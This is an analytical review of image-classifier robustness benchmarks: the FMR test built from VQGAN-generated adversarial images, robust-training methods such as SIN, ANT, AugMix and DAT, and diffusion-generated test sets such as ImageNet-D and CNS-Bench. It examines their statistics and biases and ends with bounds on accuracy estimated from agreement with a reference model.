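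Zhang and colleagues attribute Swin's large lead over the other transformers to its attention heads, the parallel channels through which patches exchange information. Training recipes don't explain the lead. Swin processes an image in four stages, each with its own number of heads. To test their explanation, they trained four versions of Swin with the same number of parameters. The perturbed accuracies in this table can be calculated from the other two columns.

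| Heads in the four stages | Standard accuracy (%) | Perturbed accuracy (%) | FMR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 8, 16 | 80.82 | 52.41 | 64.85 |
| 3, 6, 12, 24 | 81.98 | 55.32 | 67.48 |
| 4, 8, 16, 32 | 81.67 | 56.95 | 69.73 |
| 5, 10, 20, 40 | 81.05 | 56.71 | 69.97 |

FMR rises with the number of heads, but the last increase comes entirely from lower standard accuracy, since perturbed accuracy also fell. The number of heads explains only a small part of Swin's lead. Twins has the same numbers of heads as the second Swin in the table but scores seven points lower, and Visformer, with 6 heads, scores higher than ViT, which has 12.

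### Classifiers trained to be robust

Zhang and colleagues then turned to methods from the top of the ImageNet-C leaderboard, all applied to a ResNet-50:

- SIN (Stylized ImageNet) adds training images repainted in the style of other pictures, which destroys the textures but keeps the shapes.
- ANT (adversarial noise training) adds noise that a second program learns to make as harmful as possible.
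- AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of each photograph.
- DeepAugment passes photographs through image-processing networks after randomly disturbing the networks' weights.
- DAT (discrete adversarial training) changes each photograph to raise the classifier's loss and then passes it through VQGAN.

| Model | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) | Perturbed accuracy (%) | FMR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
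| ResNet-50 | 39.20 | 33.15 | 43.47 |
| SIN | 45.19 | 32.71 | 42.90 |
| ANT | 50.41 | 32.73 | 42.92 |
| ANT and SIN | 52.60 | 33.19 | 43.52 |
| DeepAugment | 52.60 | 35.33 | 46.33 |
| AugMix | 48.31 | 40.94 | 53.36 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 58.10 | 44.62 | 58.19 |
| DAT | 68.00 | 54.63 | 71.35 |

The main finding is that SIN and ANT do better than the plain ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C but not on FMR. ANT scores 11 points higher than the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C and half a point lower on FMR. Combining the two methods adds 13 points on ImageNet-C and almost nothing on FMR. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these methods fit the ImageNet-C benchmark well without being more robust in general, and that this proves the need for tests that change with the classifier.

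The two rankings still largely agree, with a rank correlation over the eight models of 0.75, or about 0.83 using the figures in the later version. The top two models are the same, and in the same order, on ImageNet-C and FMR.

ImageNet-C also measures average performance, whereas FMR comes from a search for images on which a particular classifier fails. A method can reduce ordinary mistakes under noise without removing the weaknesses that such a search exploits. ANT trains against noise, but VQGAN mostly changes textures and colours, so ANT's low FMR may mean only that resistance to noise does not help with other alterations. Taori and colleagues found this pattern when they compared synthetic tests with new collections of photographs.

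SIN is more surprising, because its training should have made the classifier rely less on texture. In a few example images made against SIN, the program had changed the object's shape, which would be consistent with the search adapting to what each classifier relies on. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

The difference between these models and the plain ResNet-50 is also very small. If all 50,000 validation images count, the standard error of an FMR near 43% is about 0.3 points, so a difference of 0.6 points between two models could easily be chance. The standard accuracies may also contain errors. The paper lists the same standard accuracy, 76.26%, for ResNet-50, ANT, the combination of ANT and SIN, and DeepAugment, which is very unlikely for four separately trained networks. For DeepAugment with AugMix, Zhang and colleagues list 76.68%, but *Enhance the Visual Representation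 via Discrete Adversarial Training*, which introduced DAT, lists 75.82%. Using the lower figure would raise that model's FMR by 0.7 points, which is more than the gap between SIN and the ResNet-50.

### Four other image generators

The finding about SIN and ANT might depend on VQGAN, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with two diffusion models (ADM and Improved DDPM), an advanced GAN (StyleGAN-XL) and Efficient-VDVAE, a variational autoencoder, which compresses images into a random code and rebuilds them. The table gives the FMR of the four models with similar scores.

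| Generator | ResNet-50 | SIN | ANT | ANT and SIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN | 43.47 | 42.90 | 42.92 | 43.52 |
| ADM | 43.84 | 43.58 | 43.21 | 43.92 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 42.93 | 42.58 | 43.29 | 44.57 |
| Improved DDPM | 42.63 | 43.43 | 44.08 | 45.26 |
| Efficient-VDVAE | 41.14 | 42.32 | 42.39 | 44.20 |

DeepAugment with AugMix comes first, AugMix second and DeepAugment third with every generator. Zhang and colleagues describe the results as consistent across generators, but the results for SIN and ANT vary. Both score below the ResNet-50 only with VQGAN and ADM, and both score above it with Improved DDPM and Efficient-VDVAE. The gains are small with all five generators. ANT never gains more than 1.5 points and DeepAugment with AugMix never more than 3.1, compared with 11 and 13 points on ImageNet-C.

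No classifier's score varies by more than three points between generators. This agreement is encouraging because it suggests that the scores reflect the classifiers more than the generator. It is also a little surprising, because a GAN and a diffusion model make different kinds of errors and respond differently to a gradient. One possible reason for the agreement is that all the runs use the same reference model and the same classifiers' gradients.

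### Did DAT train on the test's own kind of image?

DAT's score of 71.35% is by far the highest for a ResNet-50, but the generator comparison doesn't include DAT. This matters because DAT trains on VQGAN's output.

According to *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, each training step works as follows:

1. Pass a photograph through VQGAN to get a reconstruction.
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the reconstruction's pixels.
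3. Multiply the gradient by 0.1 and add it to the original photograph.
4. Pass the result through VQGAN again, and train the classifier on the output.

The FMR search changes VQGAN's latent code directly in up to 50 steps, while DAT changes the pixels once. Both use a gradient to push the image towards a higher loss, and both generate the final image with VQGAN. DAT therefore trains a classifier on images similar to those in the FMR test.

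The DAT model may not have been trained with the same generator that the FMR test uses. The FMR test uses a VQGAN trained on ImageNet, while DAT's main results use one that was trained on OpenImages, another large photograph collection, and that divides images into a finer grid. DAT's developers also tried an ImageNet VQGAN, and the ResNet-50 trained with it had a standard accuracy of 75.88%, compared with 76.52% for the main model. Zhang and colleagues list 76.57% for the DAT model they tested, so it was probably the main one.

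The developers' own results give reason to doubt that DAT is as robust in general as its FMR suggests. DAT leads DeepAugment with AugMix by 13 points in FMR. But in the developers' tests with a ResNet-50, DAT scored lower on the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R (41.9% compared with 46.8%), on sketches (27.3% compared with 32.6%) and on stylised photographs (10.8% compared with 21.2%). It scored higher under a pixel attack (30.7% compared with 27.1%).

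The 68% ImageNet-C accuracy that the FMR paper lists for DAT also looks wrong. DAT's developers report results on Hendrycks and Dietterich's error scale, where lower is better, and DAT improves the ResNet-50 only from 76.70 to 74.16. If errors scale in proportion, and 76.70 corresponds to the 39.2% accuracy that Zhang and colleagues list for the ResNet-50, then 74.16 corresponds to about 41%. The same conversion gives 52% for DeepAugment and 58% for DeepAugment with AugMix, both close to the listed values. The 68% listed for DAT is higher than the conversion gives for any ResNet-50 result in the developers' paper. Zhang and colleagues may have used a different trained model, or the figure may be a mistake.

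Without DAT, the correlation between the ImageNet-C and FMR rankings falls from 0.75 to 0.63 (and from 0.83 to about 0.74 in the later version). If DAT's true ImageNet-C accuracy is about 41%, the correlation for all eight models falls to about 0.2, because DAT then comes second to last on ImageNet-C and first on FMR. So either the rankings agree fairly well, or they disagree mainly about DAT, which was trained on VQGAN's images.

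Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how much such training can help. They used their own program to alter CIFAR-10 training images and trained a ResNet on a fixed set of them. When each model was tested on images made against it, FMR was 57.8% for the ordinary ResNet and 69.6% for the new one. Part of the rise came from a fall in standard accuracy, from 95.4% to 87.4%, but perturbed accuracy also rose, from about 55% to 61%. Zhang and colleagues consider this gain too small to make the classifier robust to their test. But if such training helps as much on ImageNet, the gain is large enough to account for much of DAT's lead over DeepAugment with AugMix.

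DAT's result under the pixel attack suggests that training on VQGAN's images may have made it more robust to images from other generators too. Testing DAT with the diffusion models and StyleGAN-XL would check this directly. If its score stayed near 71%, the original score could not be mainly due to using VQGAN for both training and testing.

### The gap between a classifier and its reference

Zhang and colleagues read FMR as the distance between a classifier and the foundation model. They think the low scores show a significant gap in robustness, which suggests that training on more diverse data would help.

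The label check, however, removes every image that the reference gets wrong, so the reference's accuracy on the accepted images is always 100%. The search also targets the classifier's weaknesses, not the reference's. So a classifier could be as robust as the reference and still score far below 100%.

Suppose that classifiers A and B both recognise the same 100 photographs. For 60 of them, some alteration fools A but not B. For 60 of them, some alteration fools B but not A. No other alteration has any effect, and the search always finds one that works. The two classifiers are equally robust, but the results depend on their roles:

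| Model under test | Reference model | A's accuracy (%) | B's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 40 | 100 |
| B | A | 100 | 40 |

A appears much less robust than B in the first run and much more robust in the second. Only a comparison of the two runs shows that A and B are equally robust.

Zhang and colleagues report no run with the roles swapped, in which the search would raise CLIP's loss and a ResNet-50 or Swin would check the labels. They did eventually fool CLIP by altering the pixels of its input images, so a search can find weaknesses in CLIP. It is still unknown whether a VQGAN search would find more weaknesses in CLIP than in a ResNet-50. CLIP's good results on new collections of photographs are better evidence that diverse training data helps than its perfect score in this test.

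FMR also isn't meaningful for the reference model itself. CLIP ViT-B/32 correctly classifies 100% of the images it accepts, and dividing this by its standard accuracy of 63.2% gives an FMR of 158%.

### Each classifier has its own images

Zhang and colleagues raise another problem with tests that adapt to the classifier. If two models are tested on different images and one scores higher, that model may be better or its images may be easier. They propose FMR as the solution because it compares each model with the same reference instead of comparing the models directly.

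CLIP classifies every image in every accepted set correctly, so its score gives no information about how difficult a set is. A common reference would solve the problem if its score varied with difficulty. For example, if CLIP got 90% of one set right and 70% of another, a tester could conclude that the second set was harder.

Another justification for comparing the scores is that researchers who study adversarial attacks normally attack each classifier separately and compare how well each one withstands the attack. The images differ, but the rules are the same. This works when the rules put equal pressure on every classifier. A pixel attack sets the same limit on the size of the change for every classifier. The FMR search sets the same limit on the number of steps, but a step moves VQGAN's code further when the classifier's loss is more sensitive to that code. Fifty steps against one network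 may therefore alter a picture much more than fifty steps against another.

To see how specific the altered images are to the network they were made against, Zhang and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images against one ResNet and tested eight other networks on them. The original ResNet's FMR was 54.2%, and the others scored between 66.2% and 70.6%. The 66.2% came from a second ResNet with the same design and training procedure, which scored about the same as networks of quite different designs. At least 12 points of the first ResNet's loss therefore came from weaknesses of that particular trained network.

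The images still lower every network's accuracy by about a third, so the networks share many weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues call this reasonable transferability. They also cite VGG, which has middling standard accuracy (93.5%) but the highest FMR (70.6%), as evidence that more accurate networks are not necessarily more robust. The comparison is fairer than most in the paper because all eight networks were tested on the same images, but it uses only one trained copy of each.

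FMR and perturbed accuracy have a correlation of 0.97 across the nine networks in this experiment. This is largely because standard accuracy varies only from 91.4% to 95.4%, so dividing by it changes little. The first ResNet also raises the correlation because it scores much lower than the other networks on both measures. The correlation does not show that the two measures would agree for models with very different standard accuracies.

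Three further experiments each compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet with a different variant, testing each network on its own images and the other's. One variant was adversarially trained with projected gradient descent (PGD), the repeated pixel attack. Another was the model trained on the program's images, and the third took only greyscale input.

| Variant | Standard accuracy (%) | Variant's FMR on its own images (%) | Variant's FMR on the ordinary ResNet's images (%) | Ordinary ResNet's FMR on the variant's images (%) |
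|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.70 | 66.18 | 95.96 | 62.41 |
| Training on generated images | 87.41 | 69.58 | 89.10 | 67.78 |
| Greyscale | 93.52 | 44.76 | 66.06 | 67.48 |

On its own images, the ordinary ResNet has an FMR of 57.79% and a standard accuracy of 95.38%.

The PGD-trained network keeps 96% of its accuracy on images made against the ordinary ResNet but only 66% on images made against itself. A tester who used the first set as a fixed benchmark would think PGD training had almost solved the problem. Zhang and colleagues reasonably take this as a reason to make new images for every classifier.

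In the greyscale comparison, the network that does better depends on which one the images were made against. The greyscale network does better by about 8 points on images made against the ordinary ResNet, while the ordinary ResNet does better by about 23 on images made against the greyscale network. As in the example with the swapped roles, each network does better on images made against the other than on images made against itself. But the greyscale network trails by more when it is the target, so it is reasonable to call the ordinary ResNet more robust to this kind of search, which its FMR alone could not establish.

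Differences in standard accuracy can also reverse a comparison. On images made against the PGD network, that network has a higher FMR than the ordinary ResNet, 66.2% compared with 62.4%, but only because its accuracy on unaltered images is ten points lower. The ordinary ResNet classifies more of the altered images correctly, about 59.5% compared with 56.7%, so it would be the better choice of the two for pictures like these.

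The ordinary ResNet's scores give a rough measure of how difficult each variant's images are, which FMR does not use. It scored 67.8% on the images made against the model trained on generated images and 67.5% on those made against the greyscale model, but only 62.4% on those made against the PGD network. By this measure, the PGD network faced the hardest images, so its own score of 66.2% is more impressive than it looks. The greyscale network's low score doesn't seem to come from an unusually hard set. A single model is an unreliable measure of difficulty because it may share more weaknesses with one variant than with another, but a tester could run ten or twenty other classifiers on each generated set and report their average score beside the FMR.

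### Repeated measurements

Zhang and colleagues give a margin of error for the program's running time but not for any accuracy or FMR. Rerunning the whole procedure would show how much the scores vary. The closest substitute is to compare results for the CIFAR-10 ResNet, which appears in several experiments with the same standard accuracy of 95.38%. Its FMR on its own images is 54.9% in the main results, 54.2% in the transfer experiment and about 57.8% in the others. The later version of the paper gives 51.7% in the main results.

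Some of the discrepancies come from differences between the paper's two versions. In the later version, Swin has an FMR of 67.26% in the main results but 69.73% in the experiment on attention heads. The second figure matches the earlier version's main results, so Zhang and colleagues apparently updated the main results but not the experiment on heads. The drop from 54.9% to 51.7% for the CIFAR-10 ResNet probably has the same cause. The revision doesn't account for the difference between 54.2% and 57.8%, because both figures appear in the earlier version. They may come from separately trained networks, but that is less likely because their standard accuracy is identical.

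One of the main results seems to come from a different step size than the one stated. Zhang and colleagues say their main experiments use the small step size, at which a ResNet-18 on nine-class ImageNet has an FMR of 23.94%. The earlier version's main table instead gives 30.28%, which is exactly the network's result at the large step size.

A difference of three or four points for what appears to be the same network is larger than several of the gaps the paper interprets. For example, VGG leads the next network by less than two points in the transfer experiment, and SIN and ANT trail the ResNet-50 by about half a point. Swin's lead of more than nine points over the other standard classifiers is much more reliable, as is AugMix's ten-point lead over the ResNet-50, a lead that appears with all five generators.

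### Leaderboards and fixed sets

Zhang and colleagues have started leaderboards that rank classifiers by this procedure. They also provide two fixed sets of generated images, one made against ConvNeXt and the other against ViT. With a fixed set, every classifier is tested on the same images, so differences in scores don't depend on separate searches. But ConvNeXt and ViT are each at a disadvantage on the set made against them. That disadvantage could be large if ImageNet classifiers behave like the CIFAR-10 ResNet, which scored 12 points below its twin. Developers could also tune their models to the images, as with any other fixed benchmark.

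## Test sets made with diffusion models and filtered by foundation models

A tester can make a shared test set without targeting a particular classifier. The tester describes a shift in words, such as "a dog in heavy snow", and a text-guided diffusion model generates pictures of it. A foundation model removes the pictures that don't show a dog, and every classifier is tested on the rest. The test sets below all use pictures from Stable Diffusion, an openly available text-to-image model.

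### Plates in the grass

A prompt can change more about an image than the tester intended. Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, prompted Stable Diffusion with "a photo of a plate in the grass", and an ImageNet classifier got only 2% of the pictures right. The main problem was the missing food rather than the grass, since plates in ImageNet usually have food on them and Stable Diffusion's were almost always empty.

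Their remedy is textual inversion, which adds a made-up word to the diffusion model's vocabulary. The model's weights stay fixed while an optimiser searches for the word vector that best helps the model reproduce ImageNet's images of plates. With this word in the prompt, accuracy was 90% on ordinary plates, 75% on plates in the grass and 6% on empty plates. To confirm the explanation, Vendrow and colleagues also photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and in the grass.

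A CLIP filter screened the pictures, with the threshold for each class set so that 80% of ImageNet's real validation photographs would pass. The filter passed 92.6% of the generated pictures with no added shift, so by CLIP's measure these generated pictures were more typical of their classes than real photographs are.

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) edits real photographs instead. One model captions the photograph, a language model changes one thing in the caption (such as the background or an adjective), and Stable Diffusion redraws the photograph to match. The paper also includes a control that the VQGAN-based tests lack, in which photographs pass through the generator without any edit. ResNet-50's accuracy was 79.9% before and after, so redrawing alone did not measurably lower it.

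The edits lowered the accuracy of four models by 4 to 8 points. In a small study of 50 edited images, people found the original label still plausible for 95%. If 5% of labels in the whole test set are wrong, they could account for up to 4 points of the drop in a model with 80% accuracy.

### How ImageNet-D combines objects and settings

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, a different team from the one behind FMR, generated pictures from simple combinations. They took 113 classes that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet, the collection of household objects in varied scenes, and paired each with every item on three lists:

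| What changes | Number of options | Example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 468 | A backpack in the wheat field |
| Texture | 47 | A knitted backpack |
| Material | 32 | A backpack made of leather |

This gives 61,811 pairs. The resulting pool of pictures was too easy to be a useful test, so they kept only the pictures that four "surrogate" models all got wrong. Three were CLIP models and the fourth was an ordinary ResNet-50. The idea is that a picture that fools several known models will probably fool an unknown one too. They tried between one and eight surrogates, and each addition lowered the accuracy of three models not used in the selection, though by less after the fourth.

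Graduate students then checked the labels. After that, ten workers on Mechanical Turk judged each picture, answering whether they could recognise the object and whether it could be used as that object. Every batch contained an obvious example of the class, an obvious non-example and two repeated pictures, and the team discarded the answers of anyone who failed on these. The 679 workers who passed reached 91% agreement. The final set has 4,835 pictures, of which 3,764 vary the background, 498 the texture and 573 the material.

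Accuracy fell sharply for all 25 models tested:

| Model | ImageNet (%) | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-D (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.7 | 32.3 | 12.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.7 | 32.7 | 9.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 64.1 | 43.7 | 21.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 54.9 | 21.9 |
| LLaVa | 79.3 | 76.0 | 49.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 77.6 | 72.0 |

LLaVa and MiniGPT-4 are chat models that accept images. Their scores are not comparable with the others because they chose between only two answers, the correct class and the wrong class to which CLIP ViT-L/14 gave the highest probability. LLaVa did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, and it scored only 36.3% on the pictures with unusual materials. That low score may be because LLaVa processes images with a CLIP encoder and the wrong answer was chosen using CLIP.

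### Choosing images by other models' mistakes

CLIP ViT-L/14 recognised the object in 94% to 96% of the pictures in the original pool, compared with 74.6% on ImageNet. Without the selection, this model would have scored higher on odd backgrounds and materials than on ordinary photographs. The 46-point drop for CLIP ViT-B/16 therefore depends heavily on how strictly the team selected the pictures.

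The selection also affects comparisons between models. Suppose that three classifiers each get 950 of 1,000 pictures right, and a tester keeps only the 50 that the first one missed. The second classifier, which is closely related to the first, misses 30 of those 50, and the third misses 10. On the selected pictures the first scores 0%, the second 40% and the third 80%, although all three are equally accurate on the whole pool.

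The main results for ImageNet-D rightly leave out the four surrogates but include other CLIP models, which are closely related to a surrogate. These models still beat every conventional classifier, none of which scored above 14.4%. Their true advantage may be larger, because the filtering may have lowered their scores.

Zhang, Pan and colleagues also applied the same selection to real ImageNet photographs, keeping those that the surrogates missed. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 11.1% on these, lower than its 21.9% on ImageNet-D. They take this as evidence that generated pictures are about as good as real ones for finding shared failures. Selection can therefore produce a drop of this size without any unusual background or material. But some of the real photographs were probably mislabelled, as most were in Guo's collection of photographs that every classifier missed.

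The same problem affects a result that seems to support the FMR study. SIN, ANT, AugMix and DeepAugment all improve a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, but none of them helps on ImageNet-D, where the plain network scores 10.2% and the four variants score between 8.8% and 10.1%. Zhang, Pan and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C doesn't capture this kind of robustness. But all five networks are ResNet-50s, and ImageNet-D consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong. (The plain network presumably scores above zero because it is a different trained copy from the one used to select the pictures.) The two tests also give different results for AugMix, which gained ten points in FMR but has the lowest score of the five here.

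### A severity scale for snow

ImageNet-D and *Dataset Interfaces* treat a shift as either present or absent. But snow can range from a few flakes to enough to bury a car, and a company that tests self-driving cars may want to know how much snow makes its classifier fail. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) varies the severity of each shift gradually.

They started from Vendrow and colleagues' learned words because plain prompts produced pictures less like ImageNet's. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 74% of the pictures generated with the learned words and 68% of those generated with ordinary class names.

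For each class and each shift, they then trained an adapter, a small set of changes to the diffusion model's weights. Training pushes the model, when asked for a plain fox, towards pictures that would also fit "a fox in heavy snow". If θ stands for the original weights and θ_LoRA for the adapter (LoRA is the name of this kind of adapter), the model that draws the picture has the weights

θ* = θ + s × θ_LoRA

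where s sets the severity. At s = 0 the picture has no added snow. Dünkel and colleagues drew each picture at six severities, from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5, starting from the same random noise each time. They left the adapter off for the first quarter of the denoising steps, which keeps the layout of the picture largely the same.

The test covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts. Eight are styles (cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo), and six are heavy snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorms.

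The severity scale has no physical unit. Raising the severity by 0.5 increased the shift, as measured by CLIP, in 73% of cases. People could clearly identify the shift in 24% of pictures at severity 1, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2 and 84% at 2.5. Snow images at severity 2 are therefore usually snowier than those at severity 1, but their shift is not necessarily equivalent to that of fog images at severity 2.

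### Removing pictures that left their class

A strong adapter can turn a fox into a snowdrift. Dünkel and colleagues call such pictures out-of-class, and earlier filters looked for them by measuring CLIP's similarity between the picture and a text such as "a picture of a fox". Their own filter combines four measurements:

- CLIP's similarity between the picture and the plain class name
- CLIP's similarity between the picture and the class name with the shift, such as "a picture of a fox in heavy snow"
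- the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the shifted picture and for the same picture at severity 0
- the same comparison using DINOv2, a model that learned from images alone, without labels or text

The filter removes a picture if at least two of the four scores fall below their thresholds. The comparison with the unshifted picture helps when CLIP doesn't link a class name well to an unusual version of the object.

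To test the filter, 14 graduate students labelled about 2,700 difficult pictures, with two people looking at each one.

| Filter | Out-of-class pictures removed (%) | Good pictures removed (%) | Correct decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's text similarity | 90 | 36 | 65 |
| All four measurements | 88 | 12 | 88 |

The good pictures that the CLIP filter removed tended to be hard to classify, so a ResNet-50 looked more robust on the pictures the filter kept than on the hand-labelled set. With the new filter, accuracy dropped by about as much as on the hand-labelled set. These direct measurements confirm that a CLIP-based label check can make a test too easy, as the primate results in the FMR study suggested. The labelled pictures covered only snow and cartoons, but a later check of 300 pictures from the whole test found only three out-of-class ones.

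Dünkel and colleagues generated 420,000 pictures and kept 192,168. They kept a picture only if its versions at all six severities passed the filter, so each severity has the same 32,028 starting pictures and any change in accuracy comes from the shift. However, if a picture's object disappears at high severity, the test leaves out the milder versions too.

### Rankings that change with severity

They tested more than 40 classifiers. The table gives accuracy averaged over the 14 shifts for some of them.

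| Model | Severity 0 (%) | 1 (%) | 1.5 (%) | 2 (%) | 2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 93 | 92 | 89 | 85 | 79 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 92 | 92 | 91 | 89 | 86 |
| ResNet-50 | 91 | 89 | 85 | 80 | 72 |
| DeiT3-B | 91 | 90 | 88 | 84 | 79 |
| ViT-B | 87 | 86 | 82 | 77 | 69 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 87 | 88 | 87 | 86 | 81 |

ResNet-50 beat CLIP by four points without a shift but trailed it by nine at the highest severity. The ranking of models can also change within a single shift. As images became more like paintings, ViT at first lost less accuracy than the other architectures and later lost more. For the cartoon style, the ranking stayed the same throughout.

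Some of these changes may be due to chance. Each shift has about 2,300 pictures per severity on average, which gives a standard error of nearly one point. Dünkel and colleagues treat two models as different when their one-standard-error ranges don't overlap, which is a lenient rule for so many comparisons. But the reversal between ResNet-50 and CLIP is far too large to be due to chance.

These reversals are the main reason Dünkel and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy at each severity instead of a single summary number. Suppose that one classifier loses five points at each step in severity, from 90% to 65%, while another stays at 90% for four severities and then falls to 60% and 45%. Both average 77.5%, but the second is the better choice for a place with light snow and the worse one for a place with blizzards.

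Dünkel and colleagues also record each picture's failure point, the lowest severity at which the classifier gets it wrong. Failures accumulated gradually in snow, whereas many in the cartoon style occurred at a severity of around 1.5. The researchers suggest that classifiers may have begun to answer "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. If so, some of these failures are debatable, because the answer describes the picture's style reasonably well.

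Their own comparisons still rely on an average, the relative corruption error, which adds up a model's extra errors over all severities and divides the sum by the same sum for AlexNet. They conclude that self-supervised pretraining, in which a network first learns from unlabelled images, improves robustness more than additional labelled data does. A supervised ViT-B scored 0.93, the same design with more labelled data 0.72, and three self-supervised versions between 0.64 and 0.73. But DeiT3-B, a ViT-B with a newer supervised training recipe and no additional data, scored 0.61. The training recipe seems to matter at least as much as the absence of labels.

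The filter may also affect the results. Dünkel and colleagues excluded ImageNet-trained models from it to avoid bias, but they tested CLIP and DINOv2 models on pictures selected using CLIP and DINOv2. The ten models with the lowest relative corruption error are all from these two families. Their training on very large image collections probably explains some of their lead, but this can't be separated from the filter's effect using the published results. ImageNet-D has the opposite bias because it consists of pictures that CLIP models misclassified.

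### Do generated pictures predict results on photographs?

According to *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026), a generated test must at least rank models in the same order as a test on real photographs. It doesn't have to reproduce each model's exact accuracy.

The ImageNet-D results can be roughly checked against results for the same models on ObjectNet, which has real photographs of the same classes. Among the 17 conventional classifiers, the rank correlation with ObjectNet is 0.70 for ImageNet-D and 0.99 for ordinary ImageNet accuracy. With the three CLIP models added, the correlations become 0.81 for ImageNet-D and 0.74 for ImageNet, because only ImageNet-D ranks CLIP at the top. So ImageNet-D showed CLIP's large advantage but ranked similar models less accurately than ImageNet did. The selection of hard pictures may explain part of this, and ObjectNet's scenes also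 differ from those in ImageNet-D.

Dünkel and colleagues made a closer comparison with OOD-CV, a collection of real photographs with shifts such as bad weather. A ResNet-50 trained on that collection's ordinary images kept an accuracy of about 95% on generated weather up to severity 1.5 and declined after that, but never to its level on the real photographs, which was 70% in snow, 66% in rain and 63% in fog. They suspect that the real photographs differ in other ways too, such as image quality and partly hidden objects. This is plausible, but those problems also occur in use, and a tester with only the generated pictures would have expected a much better result. (The fog figure comes from just 24 photographs.)

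Other recent comparisons of generated and real images give mixed results. In *GenSyn10* (2026), classifiers trained on CIFAR-10's real images scored up to 96.9% on small pictures of the same ten classes made by modern generators. *What's in Common?* (2025) reports that models that answer questions about images generally did worse on artificial scenes than on real ones, perhaps because the artificial scenes contained oddities such as a rubber duck as big as a remote control. *BYO-Eval* (2025) had such models count chess pieces in artificial pictures and in matching photographs. For most models the two sets of answers corresponded closely, but for one weaker model the correlation was only 0.64. A generated test can evidently be easier or harder than the real one, and how well it works may depend on the model being tested.

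One cause of the gap is that generated pictures have features that neural networks detect easily even when people don't. For *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), researchers described 10,400 real photographs of big cats and bears in words and had generators redraw them. A network could tell the photographs from the generated pictures with very high confidence. The researchers then trained a classifier on correctly labelled generated pictures and wrongly labelled real ones. Testing it only on generated pictures would not have revealed how badly it did on real ones. No ordinary developer would train a classifier this way, but the experiment proves that a good score on generated pictures doesn't by itself guarantee good performance on real photographs.

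Ordinary training can also produce a large gap between accuracy on generated pictures and accuracy on photographs. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) describes ResNet-50s trained entirely on generated pictures. One trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 79.6% on new pictures from the same generator and 45.5% on real photographs. One trained on pictures from the newer Qwen generator scored 97.9% and 9.9%. Better-looking pictures don't necessarily make a better substitute for photographs.

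The same thing happened on a smaller scale when Zhang, Pan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 further. With generated pictures, its accuracy rose from 8.6% to 27.9% on ImageNet-D but only from 21.5% to 26.1% on ObjectNet. With the same number of ImageNet photographs instead, it reached 10.4% on ImageNet-D and 24.8% on ObjectNet. Most of the gain on ImageNet-D probably came from familiarity with Stable Diffusion's pictures and with the particular combinations, although the gain on ObjectNet suggests the network also learned something useful about real objects.

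The best test would use both photographs and generated images of the same objects under the same shifts, and compare how many classifiers rank on each set. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) uses a similar design for simpler changes. It tests 44 models on the same 1,000 ImageNet images, both after digital corruption and after the images were photographed from a screen or from paper. For text-guided shifts, the closest equivalent so far is Vendrow and colleagues' test with a handful of plates.

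### A shared set or a new one for each classifier

A shared test set gives every classifier the same pictures and requires no access to the classifiers' weights, and people have to check its labels only once. Each result is also tied to a named condition, and "loses 19 points in heavy snow" is more useful to an engineer than a low score on pictures with strange textures.

Making a test set with diffusion models doesn't necessarily save computing time. Making the adapters and images for *CNS-Bench* took about 2,350 GPU hours. An FMR run on ImageNet takes about 15 hours per classifier, or roughly 600 hours for forty, though the GPUs and the number of images differ.

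The shared set can reveal only weaknesses that someone thought to describe. Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that changes that are hard to describe will be missing, whereas a search that follows a classifier's gradients needs no description. Once published, the set is also another fixed benchmark.

Dünkel and colleagues have released their adapters, so anyone can generate new images of the same shifts from new random noise. This partly solves the second problem, because it would stop developers from fitting their models to particular images, but a classifier trained on Stable Diffusion's output would still have its advantage.

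## Estimating accuracy on unlabelled real images

A tester who already has photographs from the place where a classifier will be used doesn't need to generate any. For example, an ecologist with 50,000 pictures from a new camera trap has the right lighting, background and proportion of empty frames, but no labels. The simplest way to estimate accuracy without labels is to count how often the classifier agrees with a reference model. The more often the reference model is wrong, the further this agreement rate can be from the classifier's accuracy.

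### A bound from the reference's mistakes

When the reference is right about a photograph, the classifier agrees with it exactly when the classifier is also right. Such photographs count the same way towards agreement and accuracy, so the two can differ only on photographs that the reference gets wrong. There the classifier can do one of three things:

- It gives the right answer, which counts towards accuracy but not agreement.
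- It gives the same wrong answer as the reference, which counts towards agreement but not accuracy.
- It gives a different wrong answer, which counts towards neither.

Therefore

agreement − accuracy = share with the same wrong answer − share where only the classifier is right

A classifier's accuracy can't differ from its rate of agreement with the reference by more than the reference's error rate, because the two differ only on images the reference mislabels. If a classifier agrees with a 90%-accurate reference on 75% of photographs, its accuracy is between 65% and 85%. It is 65% if the classifier repeats all the reference's mistakes and 85% if it correctly labels every photograph the reference gets wrong.

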